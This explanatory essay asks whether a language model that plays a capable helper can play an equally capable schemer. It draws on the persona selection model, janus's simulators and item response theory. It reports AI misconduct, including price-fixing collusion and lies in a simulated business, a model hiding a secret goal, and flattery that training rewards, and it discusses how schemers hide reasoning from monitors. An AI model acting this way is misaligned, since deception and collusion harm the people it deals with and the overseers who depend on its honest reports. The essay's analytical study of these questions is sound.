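# Whether a language model that can play a capable helper can play an equally capable schemer

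## Language models, their characters, and what "equally capable" means

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The same network can write the lines of a patient tutor, a bored clerk or a swindler, depending on the preceding text. Companies then train it further so that it usually writes the part of one helpful character in conversations with users. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a model that can plan, persuade and write software well as a helper can do those things equally well as a schemer who works against the people it deals with. Answering that question requires a definition of "equally well", which is harder to give than it seems.

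### How predicting text produces characters

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}) to every token x_i that might come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from this conditional probability distribution, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts real documents well. The result is called a predictor, or base model.

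People aren't part of that objective, but a network will predict dialogue better if it tracks what a speaker believes and wants, because what the speaker says next depends on both. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated the effect with a small network trained on 10,000 articles from an invented encyclopedia. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of propositions, A; a third believed a different set, B; and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, and no label gave the author's type. Of the articles the trained network wrote, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed both. A simple classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state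 to the average for A articles, the network produced A propositions 89% of the time.

So a network with no consistent beliefs of its own can distinguish several authors and write as one of them on demand. But the experiment tested an easy case, because the types of author were equally common and none of them had anything to hide.

Natural text is full of people who hide things. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. She doesn't know that David has been after the same job for months. He gives her a lukewarm reference, which hurts her chances. To continue a story like this one, a single network has to represent both Linda's trust and David's quiet betrayal within a few sentences, and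 keep track of what David knows that Linda doesn't.

A person can talk about David's aims without believing that the network has aims. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the longer post, compares this to how readers discuss Hamlet's psychology without believing that he exists.

Older models managed this unevenly. In one of the samples that Andreas collected from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, Syd eats Lou's lunch and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that Lou will not notice. In another, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but their mother always made it for them in childhood. Two other samples are more relevant here because they show the model writing a character who lacks an answer the model can produce. In the first, Pat is a physicist and correctly predicts that a bowling ball and a leaf will fall at the same rate in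 a vacuum chamber. In the second, Pat has never seen the demonstration and predicts that the ball will land first, and the text goes on to explain why that is wrong.

A character can therefore be less capable than the model that writes it, but not reliably more capable. Marks and colleagues point out that the model's own capabilities limit how well it can carry out a character's intentions, much as an author who thinks water boils at 50°C will struggle to write a competent chemist. This limit is the same for every character the model writes. The dispute is over how close each character comes to it.

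### How the Assistant becomes the default

A base model continues whatever document it receives. To get help from it, a developer supplies a document in which help is the likely continuation, usually a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". One early document of this kind put fourteen conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. This is called conditioning, because the context makes some characters more probable than others without changing the network.

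Conditioning continues throughout the conversation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) likens this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to be thinking of an object. The model does not settle on one, so if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. On this account, a character is also a range of candidates that narrows as the text grows, which is why a user can coax a model into a part that its designers never intended.

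Post-training makes the default sturdier. Developers run the model through user–Assistant dialogues and adjust its parameters so that the responses they prefer become more likely. Under the persona selection model, each training example works as evidence about who the Assistant is. Pretraining leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. If c is a candidate character, x an input and y the response that the developer rewards, the update resembles Bayes' rule:

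P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

Training a model to answer y makes characters who would have answered y more likely and other characters less likely. A manipulative Assistant becomes improbable, but the network may still have the abilities it would need to write one.

Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of this picture, in which post-training only reweights, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also accept that post-training can add skills. For instance, no character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, and the model learns that the Assistant knows it. The formula does not specify whether a skill learned this way is available to other characters.

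### Fidelity, competence and propensity

Someone who calls a model "good at playing villains" may have any of three things in mind.

Fidelity is how closely a portrayal matches the character described. If a model writes a con man's monologue with well-placed flattery and false modesty, the portrayal has high fidelity. Competence is how well the character, as played, achieves its own aims. The con man's competence could be tested by having him exchange messages with a wary stranger and seeing whether he gets the money. Propensity is how often a model takes on a character or behaviour without being asked to. A customer-service model that swindles one caller in ten thousand without being prompted has a small propensity to swindle, however skilled it is at swindling.

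Linda and David are evidence of fidelity. David's reference harms the candidate because the narrator says it does. Nobody had to write a letter that a hiring committee would consider fair but that would still lead it to reject the candidate. In fiction, the model writes both the crook and the victim, so the victim falls for whatever the plot requires. A model can be excellent at this and still fail to deceive anyone real, while a model that plays a swindler unconvincingly can still get money from a careless enough victim.

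The distinction between ability and tendency is familiar in AI testing. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, define a capability as what a subject can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Their battery covers 28 propensities, including cooperativeness and Machiavellianism, each on a scale from −3 to +3. A model's score for Machiavellianism therefore describes its tendencies and does not measure its skill at manipulation.

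Counting a model's false statements would overstate its propensity to play an adversarial character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* distinguishes a model that makes something up, a model that plays an honest character but has the wrong information in its weights, and a model that plays a deceiver. All three produce false statements, but only the last is playing an adversarial character.

### Strong and weak symmetry

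Let S(M, c, t) be the success rate of model M, playing character c, on task t, judged by the character's own aims. Let c₊ be a cooperative character and c₋ an adversarial one, and let t₊ and t₋ be tasks of equal difficulty for them. The claim of symmetric transfer has a weaker and a stronger version.

- **Strong symmetry:** S(M, c₊, t₊) = S(M, c₋, t₋). The model is as competent in the hostile character as in the helpful one.
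- **Weak symmetry:** if S(M, c₊, t₊) is high, some change to the prompt or some further training turns M into a model M′ for which S(M′, c₋, t₋) is just as high. A model competent in one character can be made competent in the other.

Weak symmetry is close to trivial if any amount of further training counts, because a developer could train the model to play a schemer for as long as it took. The claim has content once someone sets a limit, such as a paragraph of instructions or a few hundred training examples. Strong symmetry matters most when a deployed model slips into a hostile character by itself, since that character would have all of the Assistant's skill from the start, while weak symmetry matters most when a person sets out to build a capable schemer from a capable helper.

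### Why "equal difficulty" is the hard part

Suppose a model succeeds 73% of the time as an honest tax adviser and 50% of the time as a tax cheat. Strong symmetry seems to have failed. But consider the standard formula of item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that models test scores, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, take as their starting point:

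P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success rises with ability. With a = 1, an adviser of ability 2 succeeds 73% of the time at a task of difficulty 1. The cheat's 50% would follow if his ability and the task's difficulty were both 1, or if both were 2. Strong symmetry amounts to the claim that θ stays the same when the character changes, and we can test this only if we estimate b from something other than these scores.

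The usual way to estimate a task's difficulty, b, is to give the task to a population of test takers and call it hard if most of them fail. This is close to circular here. If assistant training had made every model in the population worse at playing villains, hostile tasks would be rated very difficult, and the weakness would show up as high b rather than low ability.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measure difficulty without reference to a population. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, each scored from 0 to 5 and above, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 test items. Their work also shows why a single figure for difficulty is not enough. The classic false-belief puzzle, in which Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she did not see Anne move it, may be at level 4 for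 mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A hard syllogism may be at level 4 for logic and level 0 for mind modelling. A model with strong logic and weaker mind modelling will solve the syllogism and fail the false-belief puzzle, although each is at level 4 on its most demanding scale.

Repairing a customer's software requires less modelling of the customer's mind than persuading them that sabotaged software is sound. If a model repairs well but persuades badly, the gap may have nothing to do with playing a schemer. An honest character with an equally delicate task of persuasion might do just as badly.

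Long conversations also make scheming harder. Zhou and colleagues note that ten easy sums are harder to pass when marked as one item that is right only if every sum is right, though the arithmetic is the same. Many deceptions are like this, because one slip can expose the schemer. If a schemer gets through each message with probability 0.95, he survives twenty messages about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰, treating the slips as independent). A helper who gets nineteen of twenty messages right is doing well. A schemer also needs a secret that stays the same from one message to the next, and the game of twenty questions suggests that a model with no private notes may not have one. A hidden monologue in which the model can record its plan largely removes this handicap, so the handicap tells us about the experimental set-up and little about the character.

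Then there is reluctance. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe that a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion. They model such cases with two limits, l and u, between which a tendency helps:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, and both a reckless chooser and a very timid one will miss it. For some tasks, however, perhaps including a ruthless sales pitch, more of the tendency never hurts. In that case u goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1, and the formula reduces to the ability formula given earlier. Growing willingness to manipulate and growing skill at manipulation then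 produce the same curve, so success rates alone cannot show whether a model that fails is unable or unwilling to manipulate. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wanted to measure tendencies, so they avoided the problem by writing test items so easy that ability would hardly matter. Measuring a schemer's skill instead requires removing the reluctance and keeping the task hard.

Some people hold that a language model uses the same knowledge and reasoning for every character it writes, so a model that can play a capable helper can play an equally capable schemer. The persona selection model lends this view some support. Others hold that competence depends on which character the model plays and on what its training text and later training happened to contain. The two sides disagree on four questions. When a model plays a villain badly, is it unable to do better or only reluctant? When one model takes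 both sides of the same task, does it do as well on the hostile side as on the cooperative one? Do skills gained in assistant training carry over to hostile characters, including those that appear through emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad conduct produces broadly hostile behaviour? And do larger models play every sort of character better, or do they improve faster at playing heroes than villains?

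## The case that a model able to play a helper can play a schemer as well

People who think that a model's skill does not depend on its character usually begin with how the model produces characters. The best-known version of their argument dates from September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, according to *janus simulators*, Astral Codex Ten's essay about it.

### One rule for every agent

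In *Simulators* (2022), janus, the pen name of a researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compares a language model to a law of physics. A law of motion takes the present state of some matter and gives the next state. The same law applies to a surgeon and a poisoner, regardless of their aims. In a language model, the text so far corresponds to the present state, and the network corresponds to the law. janus calls the network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar observation shortly after GPT-3 came out, calling the model a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or perhaps an engine that can drive them.

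The post, which includes some passages by GPT-3 that janus pasted in, gives the example of a prompt about a desperate smuggler who has to get radioactive material across a guarded border for al-Qaeda. The model continues with the logistics: whom to contact, how to pay the first bribe, and how to get a visa. An honest freight agent would think about many of the same things. But nobody tested whether the plan would work, so the example is evidence of fidelity but little evidence of competence.

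The comparison with physics also fits a base model better than a post-trained one. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless sum about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The text broke off during the user's turn, just before the result, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its preference for harmless tasks had affected words that were not the Assistant's, and this happened across many versions of the test. The base model typically gave each side about 50%. So post-training can make the "law" favour some outcomes over others. The test measured propensity, though, and a model that leans away from poisoners could still write a very capable one when a story requires it.

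### From any goal to any character

janus turns the analogy into a general claim, the prediction orthogonality thesis. According to this thesis, a model that aims at prediction can simulate agents with any objectives, and with "any degree of optimality (bounded above but not below by the model's power)". A strong model can write a fool, but a weak model can't write a genius.

Let K(M) be the power of model M. For every objective g and every level of skill s ≤ K(M), there is some context x such that M, given x, writes an agent that pursues g with skill s. K does not depend on g, so someone who thinks that models play schemers less capably than helpers has to replace K(M) with K(M, g), a limit that depends on the objective.

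janus presents the thesis as a corollary of an older one. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligence and final goals are independent, so that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The preference may be irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner, with every dental appointment on a Tuesday.

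Bostrom finds support for his thesis in David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a person could learn everything a good doctor knows without acquiring any wish to heal. Bostrom adds that his thesis would hold even if Hume was wrong, for example if an agent's standing desires were strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced. The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and he says in a footnote that it does not make them easy to build.

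Bostrom's thesis differs from the one about language models. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that people use "orthogonality" for two claims. The post described a common assumption that an AI's goals can be cleanly separated from its core intelligence. The commenter knew the term as the claim that, for any goal, some possible AI would pursue it. That claim would hold even if each goal needed a separate machine (for every goal g, there is a machine M). But for a model that plays a helper to play a schemer too, the same machine has to serve both goals (there is a machine M such that, for every goal g …).

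janus crosses this gap with two assumptions: agents can in principle be predicted, and one model can predict many of them. Both are reasonable. "In principle", however, covers an ideal predictor, while an actual network is of limited size and has learned from a finite amount of text. The post allows for this in part by restricting its claim to networks that have really taken on the aim of prediction. A network that has learned to predict surgeons well and poisoners roughly would not refute the thesis about ideal predictors. It would, though, be a bad poisoner.

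### The Assistant as one setting of a general ability

Marks and colleagues reach a similar view by asking why post-training produces the kind of Assistant it does. In pretraining, a model learns to write many kinds of agents pursuing their goals in different circumstances. They call this ability "meta-agency", because a developer can repurpose it by supplying particular goals, beliefs and tendencies. Once a network has this ability, it can fit the training examples more easily by adjusting a character it can already write than by learning to pursue goals from scratch. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

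If this is right, the Assistant plans with the same faculty that a base model used for David when he gave Linda her lukewarm reference, not with one of its own. Marks and colleagues were explaining where the Assistant comes from, not comparing it with schemers, but their account implies that a schemer would draw on the same general ability, up to the same limit.

They also give an example of the Assistant using its skills against the people it dealt with. Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated business with instructions to maximise profit, colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. A goal that rewarded this behaviour was enough to produce it, without a new character. We can't tell from the example whether the model lied as skilfully as it would have bargained honestly.

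One doubt about this picture is that post-training may do more than adjust existing characters. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, which suggests that later training mostly draws out existing abilities. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch. If the Assistant learns a skill from scratch, this picture gives no reason to expect other characters to have it too.

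### Why a predictor may be cleverer than the people it predicts

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training on human writing doesn't limit a model to being as clever as the humans who wrote it. If so, the helper and the schemer could both be cleverer than those humans. Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, and one line is "8,633, 89, 97". Whoever wrote the line could pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right meets the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the rest. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a language model to manage this with large primes, but he argues that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after the model has matched the author.

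Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. A newspaper reports events that nobody could have foreseen, and a writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict in a fixed number of steps per word. Text also contains mistakes, which a model can predict without being as error-prone as the writer, just as an actress who knows you well enough to foresee your errors can reproduce them on stage without being prone to them herself.

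Suppose the training text includes a swindler's letters. To predict them well, a model should keep track of what he knows, what he thinks his victim knows and which facts he is avoiding. It may even have to anticipate the slip that gives him away, which he doesn't foresee. Yudkowsky's argument applies to these letters as much as to a textbook. So on the symmetric view, the upper limit on a model's skill in either role can be higher than the skill of any particular text's author, honest or not.

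Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under Yudkowsky's post. He agreed that such models are best thought of as predictors and that in the limit they would become much smarter than humans. He then asked whether a model does its most useful thinking before it predicts someone's words or through the predicted words themselves, as when it writes out a person's reasoning. One test is to ask a model how a news story will turn out, and then ask it to write out a person reasoning step by step about the same question. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps that people take. Christiano thought each method would be smarter in some ways, since the model has a lot of tacit knowledge that people lack, but that copying human steps was more useful for most economically relevant work. He expected AI to transform the world well before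 models reached the limit, so he considered the question still empirical.

His distinction matters a lot for how well a model can play a schemer. If the network developed an ability by learning to predict people, that ability exists before the model plays any character, and every character might draw on it. But an ability that works by copying human steps depends on somebody having written the steps down. Engineers explain at length how they found a bug, while embezzlers seldom publish their methods, so a model could play a fine engineer and a mediocre embezzler. A defender of symmetry can answer that the same steps are useful in more than one profession. An embezzler could learn from an auditor's manual, for instance, which records to worry about.

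Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of the training task shows much about a model's ability. Suppose you could see your opponent's move in rock paper scissors in advance, but only in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, yet a program that wins 33% of its games has done nothing impressive. Yudkowsky's argument therefore removes one supposed cap on ability, but it doesn't show how capable a given model is. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong added that the question of what a model trained only to predict human text could do had become academic by 2024, because developers were also using synthetic data and training from human feedback.

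### The argument in premises

The symmetric view combines these ideas into an argument with three premises:

1. Knowledge and planning belong to the network, and every character can draw on them.
2. It takes comparatively little extra information to fix a character.
3. Planning works in the same way whatever the goal.

If all three hold, replacing the helper with a schemer changes a short description but doesn't change the competence. The schemer should then do as well as the helper on equally difficult tasks.

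The third premise comes from Bostrom, who holds that a search for good plans can serve any goal. For example, the organisers of a surprise party need a cover story, a list of who knows what, and a way to get the guest of honour to the right place at the right time. Someone planning an ambush needs the same things, so the two plans take almost the same reasoning even though their goals differ.

Direct demonstrations support the second premise. Fourteen sample conversations were once enough to set up a rudimentary Assistant, and Marks and colleagues got a schemer with less text. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the eleven words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of" and let the model continue. It filled in the goal of making paperclips, decided to keep the conversation on general differences between AI systems, and then gave the user an ordinary friendly answer.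 Marks and colleagues think the model took the paperclips from discussions of AI takeover, where they are a common example. Hiding a goal that nobody has asked about is very easy, but the example shows that a few words can change what the character is trying to do.

Bayes' rule explains why so few words can be enough. If a certain kind of schemer has a prior probability of one in a million, text that is a million times more likely to come from him than from anyone else raises his probability to about one half. A factor of a million is about 20 bits of information. That is the information needed to select a character the model can already write, and it doesn't include any needed to teach him something new.

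Yudkowsky objects to one version of this premise, in which a predictor consists of a powerful part that can play anyone and a weaker part that works out whom to play. Identifying a speaker precisely from what he has said so far may be harder than speaking as he does. Christiano also thought that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" was probably a bad description of what these models do. But the symmetric view doesn't depend on that description, because a user who asks for a patient embezzler with a grudge against his employer has already told the model whom to play.

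The first premise matters most, because the second depends on it. A short description of a schemer is enough only if the character can already use the model's skills. If a model's skill at software depended partly on the Assistant's voice, the description would also have to restore that skill, and it would no longer be short. A skill can be stored in a network without being equally easy for every character to use, even though all characters run on the same network and interpretability researchers have found internal features that several of them share. Similarly, a person may know a poem by heart but be able to recite it only from the first line.

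The helper's own work gives some support to the first premise. When a user forwards an email that claims to be from a bank and asks whether it is genuine, the Assistant can answer well only by considering what a fraudster would want from this person, what he would ask for next, and why the message mentions a deadline. Advising someone on a negotiation requires similar guesses about what the other side is hiding. A helper that didn't understand deceivers would be a poor helper, so developers who train for helpfulness have a reason to keep that understanding accurate.

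However, understanding a fraud is easier than committing one, because the fraudster has to get every detail right and one mistake can expose the email. Similarly, an excellent critic of plays may be unable to write one. The gap is smaller for a language model in one respect, because a model that assigns accurate probabilities to what a fraudster will say next can write his reply by sampling from them. But the helper only had to judge whether the email was genuine, and a model may be able to do that from a few familiar signs without being able to continue the correspondence.

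### Expected mistakes

One objection is that a model trained to predict human text learns to reproduce people's mistakes. janus acknowledges that the agents in the data rarely act optimally for their goals. Stories also often feature an ambitious villain who is ruined by an oversight, so a good predictor will write the oversight. Jan Kulveit, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, suggested that the simplest way to predict someone's systematic error is often to reproduce the process that led to it. The model would then be running the villain's bad reasoning instead of its own better reasoning.

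Defenders of symmetry accept this and reply that a clever villain has to be asked for. A discussion of chess in the same comments shows how asking could help. A commenter called titotal pointed out that a model trained on human games will learn to play human chess, mistakes included. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome first. If the winner's name comes before the moves, a user can begin with the statement that White wins and let the model fill in the game. By Bayes' rule,

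P(move | position, White wins) ∝ P(move | position) · P(White wins | position, move)

Suppose that human players in some position choose a cautious move 70% of the time and win 40% of those games. The other 30% of the time they choose a sharp move and win 80%. A model imitating these players writes the sharp move 30% of the time. Adding a statement that the player won raises this to 0.24/0.52, or about 46%. This is an improvement, but the model still writes the worse move more often. titotal was not persuaded and answered that the model would still be pattern-matching on human games.

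The formula also implies another difficulty for schemers. Stating that White wins raises the probability of both good moves by White and blunders by Black. Similarly, a model asked for the story of a successful fraud can make the fraud succeed by writing a gullible victim. A real victim writes his own replies, so only the improvement in the fraudster's part remains. A request that describes the fraudster's ability should therefore work better than one that describes his success.

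The objection applies to helpers too. A base model that continues a thread on a medical forum will write the advice of an average member, including the errors such a member would make. The Assistant does better because its developers used post-training to teach it to give good answers. A villain described in one line has had no comparable training, so if he performs worse than the Assistant, that counts against strong symmetry but not against weak symmetry. A fairer comparison would give him a description as demanding as the Assistant's training.

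### The author's ceiling

The other objection is that a character can be no cleverer than its author. This hardly weakens the symmetric view, because the same limit would apply to the helper and the schemer, though the two could then be equal only because the model's own ability limits both.

Human authors seem to get around the ceiling. They write wits who are quicker than they are and detectives who are more brilliant. One way they do this is by taking more time than the character does. A novelist can spend a week on a retort that the character makes at once. A language model normally has the opposite problem, as Yudkowsky points out, because it has a fixed number of steps for each word. It can gain some time by writing out its reasoning before the character speaks, and nothing about this method favours helpers over schemers.

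The other method is to work backwards. A crime writer chooses the murderer first and then plants the clues, so the detective appears to solve a problem that the writer never had to solve. This works only because the writer controls the whole story, and a model does not have that control when it plays a doctor for a real patient or a swindler for a real victim.

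## The case that competence depends on which character is played

On the symmetric view, a model has one ceiling, K(M), for every character it writes. Opponents think the ceiling also depends on the character's aims, for four reasons. Three of these would tend to make a hostile character weaker than the helper: training text contains few good records of successful deceit, deceiving people takes more work than helping them, and developers give a model thorough practice only as the helper. The fourth is that, in the text a model learns from, an author's skill can be evidence about the author's motives. This would make a hostile author more likely whenever a user asks for work that no human could produce.

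### Few records of successful deceit

A fraud that succeeds leaves little text behind. Suppose there are 100,000 frauds and investigators uncover 5% of them. Reporters or courts write up half of those 5,000, and one in a thousand of the other fraudsters publishes a memoir or an anonymous confession. That makes 2,500 accounts of frauds that failed and 95 of frauds that worked. About 96% of the frauds in the written record failed, although 95% of all the frauds succeeded. A model trained on this record would learn far more about the mistakes that expose a fraud than about the methods that conceal one.

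Novels don't supply the missing examples of skilled scheming. Outright villains are scarce in at least one collection of characters from novels that researchers use to test role-play, and the villains who do appear are poor examples to learn from. Readers can't enjoy a deception they never notice, so the author reveals it through a soliloquy, a remark by the narrator, or a friend who sees through the villain. The villain also usually loses. A model that learned scheming from such scenes might write a schemer who explains himself to the person he is trying to fool.

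The plot can also expose a schemer who makes no mistake. Marks and colleagues point out that a model may be continuing a whole story as well as playing a character. Their example is a story like *Breaking Bad*, in which the Assistant is helpful at first and becomes corrupt later without ever planning to. By the same reasoning, a schemer could give himself away at the end of a conversation because that is when schemers in stories do so.

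Fictional AIs are especially bad role models. Marks and colleagues mention the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They also report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make as many paperclips as possible.

The secret goal in the Claude Opus 4 completion was also to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's post-training would have encouraged this goal. Right after mentioning the goal, the character reasoned that it "isn't detectable unless I explicitly mention it". He also had no plan, and nothing in his answer to the user would have helped to make paperclips. The model faithfully portrayed a well-known character who isn't very good at scheming. But the friendly answer, which was the only part a victim would have read, showed no sign of the caricature.

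Research on the internal activity of networks gives another hint that models play villains as caricatures. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose results Marks and colleagues summarise, found a pattern of internal activity that makes a model's character "evil" when researchers strengthen it. The pattern breaks down into more specific ones, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Manipulation is useful to a con man, but insulting his victims and telling them about conspiracies would drive most of them away. A model that becomes "evil" in this way may acquire a villain's skills along with habits that reveal it as a villain.

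In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave much the same description of the hostile characters that had appeared in practice. They were overt, they wrote their hostile reasoning where developers could read it, and researchers could elicit them with invented scenarios. He traced the more melodramatic behaviour, such as blackmail, to fiction about AI.

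But Hubinger doesn't expect this to last. He imagines four characters a model might play. Two are AIs from fiction with less than human ability, one aligned with human interests and one misaligned. The other two are superintelligent AIs, again one aligned and one misaligned, based on the model's best guess about how real ones would behave. Training that rewards success selects against the superintelligent characters while the model is too weak to play them well, and favours them once it is strong enough. The misaligned superintelligence would then be much better at hiding than the misaligned AI from fiction. If Hubinger is right, a stronger model need not be limited to caricature, because it can work out how a competent schemer would behave without having read about one.

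Supporters of symmetry can add that the written record of deception is larger than it looks. Successful deceivers leave behind many phishing emails, sales letters and pieces of propaganda. A few percent of people are psychopaths, most of whom hide it, and they too post reviews and answer forum questions. A predictor learns to imitate this whole mixture of people, and the exaggerated versions of them in fiction, from many examples of flattery, greed and deceit.

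Most of the people in the mixture are honest much of the time and lie now and then, not always well. So a character the prompt says little about will probably be a mediocre liar, just as he would be a mediocre doctor.

The scarcity of examples is a stronger argument for some skills than for others. A model can learn to write persuasive phishing emails from existing ones. But running a fraud for five years takes a long series of decisions, most of which the model would have to work out because nobody wrote them down. Opponents have a good case that a one-line description of a villain will not get the model to try to work them out.

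### The extra work of deceiving

Suppose a bookkeeper has stolen £4,000 and covered the loss with an invoice from a fictitious supplier. When an auditor asks about the invoice, the bookkeeper has to remember where the money went, what the supplier supposedly delivered, and what the auditor already knows or suspects. An honest bookkeeper can answer the same question by looking in the ledger.

True statements can't contradict one another, so an honest speaker stays consistent without effort. A liar has to check each new claim against his earlier ones and against anything the auditor could look up. Ten statements form 45 pairs that could conflict, and twenty form 190. Most pairs will consist of unrelated statements, but the work still grows faster than the conversation. The liar also has to do it alone, because he can't ask an honest colleague to check his story for flaws.

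Language models make mistakes that would do more damage to a schemer than to an honest helper. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, told the user that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself and apologised. They suspect that the network predicted two conflicting traits in the Assistant, being knowledgeable and answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. An honest tutor or shopkeeper can recover from such mistakes by apologising, but a dishonest bookkeeper would find it much harder to recover after denying that his supplier has an address and then giving one.

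So hostile characters should fail more often, but this counts against symmetry only if they fail more often than a cooperative character would under the same load. For comparison, suppose a firm hires an actor to play the thieving bookkeeper for trainee auditors, who know it is an exercise and want him to make it difficult. He has to keep up the same false story as the thief, but he does it to help the trainees.

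Suppose a model satisfies the auditor in 90% of runs as the honest bookkeeper, 60% as the actor and 60% as the thief. The drop from 90% to 60% comes from the task, so the result is consistent with the model being equally capable in each character. If the thief satisfies the auditor in only 40% of runs, something about the character accounts for the further 20-point drop. The model may be worse at playing thieves, or it may be holding back.

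Deceit also has advantages that the argument leaves out. An estate agent who is willing to lie about a damp house can tell each buyer whatever that buyer most wants to hear, an option an honest agent doesn't have. Lying may well be easier than honesty when the exchange is short and the buyer can't check anything. The extra work of lying matters most in long dealings with alert people, which is also where a schemer could do the most harm.

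Private notes help a schemer keep its story straight, so it will deceive users better. But developers can read the notes even when users can't, which makes the schemer easier to catch. Hubinger counts hostile reasoning in plain view among the things that make today's misaligned characters easy to detect.

The helper's work sometimes calls for similar care. A company may tell the Assistant to keep certain instructions confidential, and the Assistant then has to remember what it can tell the customer. Marks and colleagues advise developers to train it to say that it can't share such information, rather than that it doesn't know, because rewarding the untrue answer would make the Assistant a character more willing to lie. This training gives the Assistant practice at keeping secrets but not at maintaining a false story.

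### Practice in only one part

In post-training, developers reward the model for writing programs that run and explanations that users understand while it plays the Assistant. They don't reward it for playing an embezzler who escapes detection. If some of what the model learns is tied to the Assistant character, the hostile characters it plays will be less capable than the Assistant.

The argument can be put in terms of the ability θ from item response theory. Let θ₀ be the ability that pretraining gives to every character, G the ability that post-training adds to the Assistant, and τ(c) the share of this gain that character c can use:

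θ(c) = θ₀ + τ(c) · G

The Assistant's τ is 1, and under strong symmetry the schemer's is too. Suppose instead that the schemer can use only half the gain, so its τ is 0.5. If θ₀ = 1 and G = 1.5, the Assistant has an ability of 2.5 and the schemer 1.75. On a task of difficulty 2, with a = 1, the Assistant succeeds 62% of the time and the schemer 44%.

The gap in ability is (1 − τ)G, so it widens as developers do more post-training, unless τ rises too. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training will leave more room for models to learn new things from scratch, which would strengthen this argument. But developers increased post-training substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had no sense that thinking about assistants as characters from pretraining had become less useful for predicting their behaviour.

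The practice is less one-sided than it looks, because users also ask the Assistant for villains, such as antagonists for novels and opponents for games, and rate the convincing ones higher. Marks and colleagues compare this sort of training to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully. Training a model to play villains could therefore make it much better at them without making the Assistant less kind.

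Ordinary training for helpfulness may also reward manipulation by accident. When people score a model's answers, they sometimes prefer one that flatters them or sounds surer than it should. The model has already learned flattery and false confidence from human writers, so the Assistant's answers will occasionally contain them, and each high score makes them more frequent. This trains the Assistant in skills that a swindler needs.

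Hubinger is more worried about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company for profit. An agent that does well at these tasks will tend to gather resources and influence, and to protect itself from interference. In late 2025 he thought that developers had done little training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it. Such training would give a schemer's planning skills to whatever character the model was playing.

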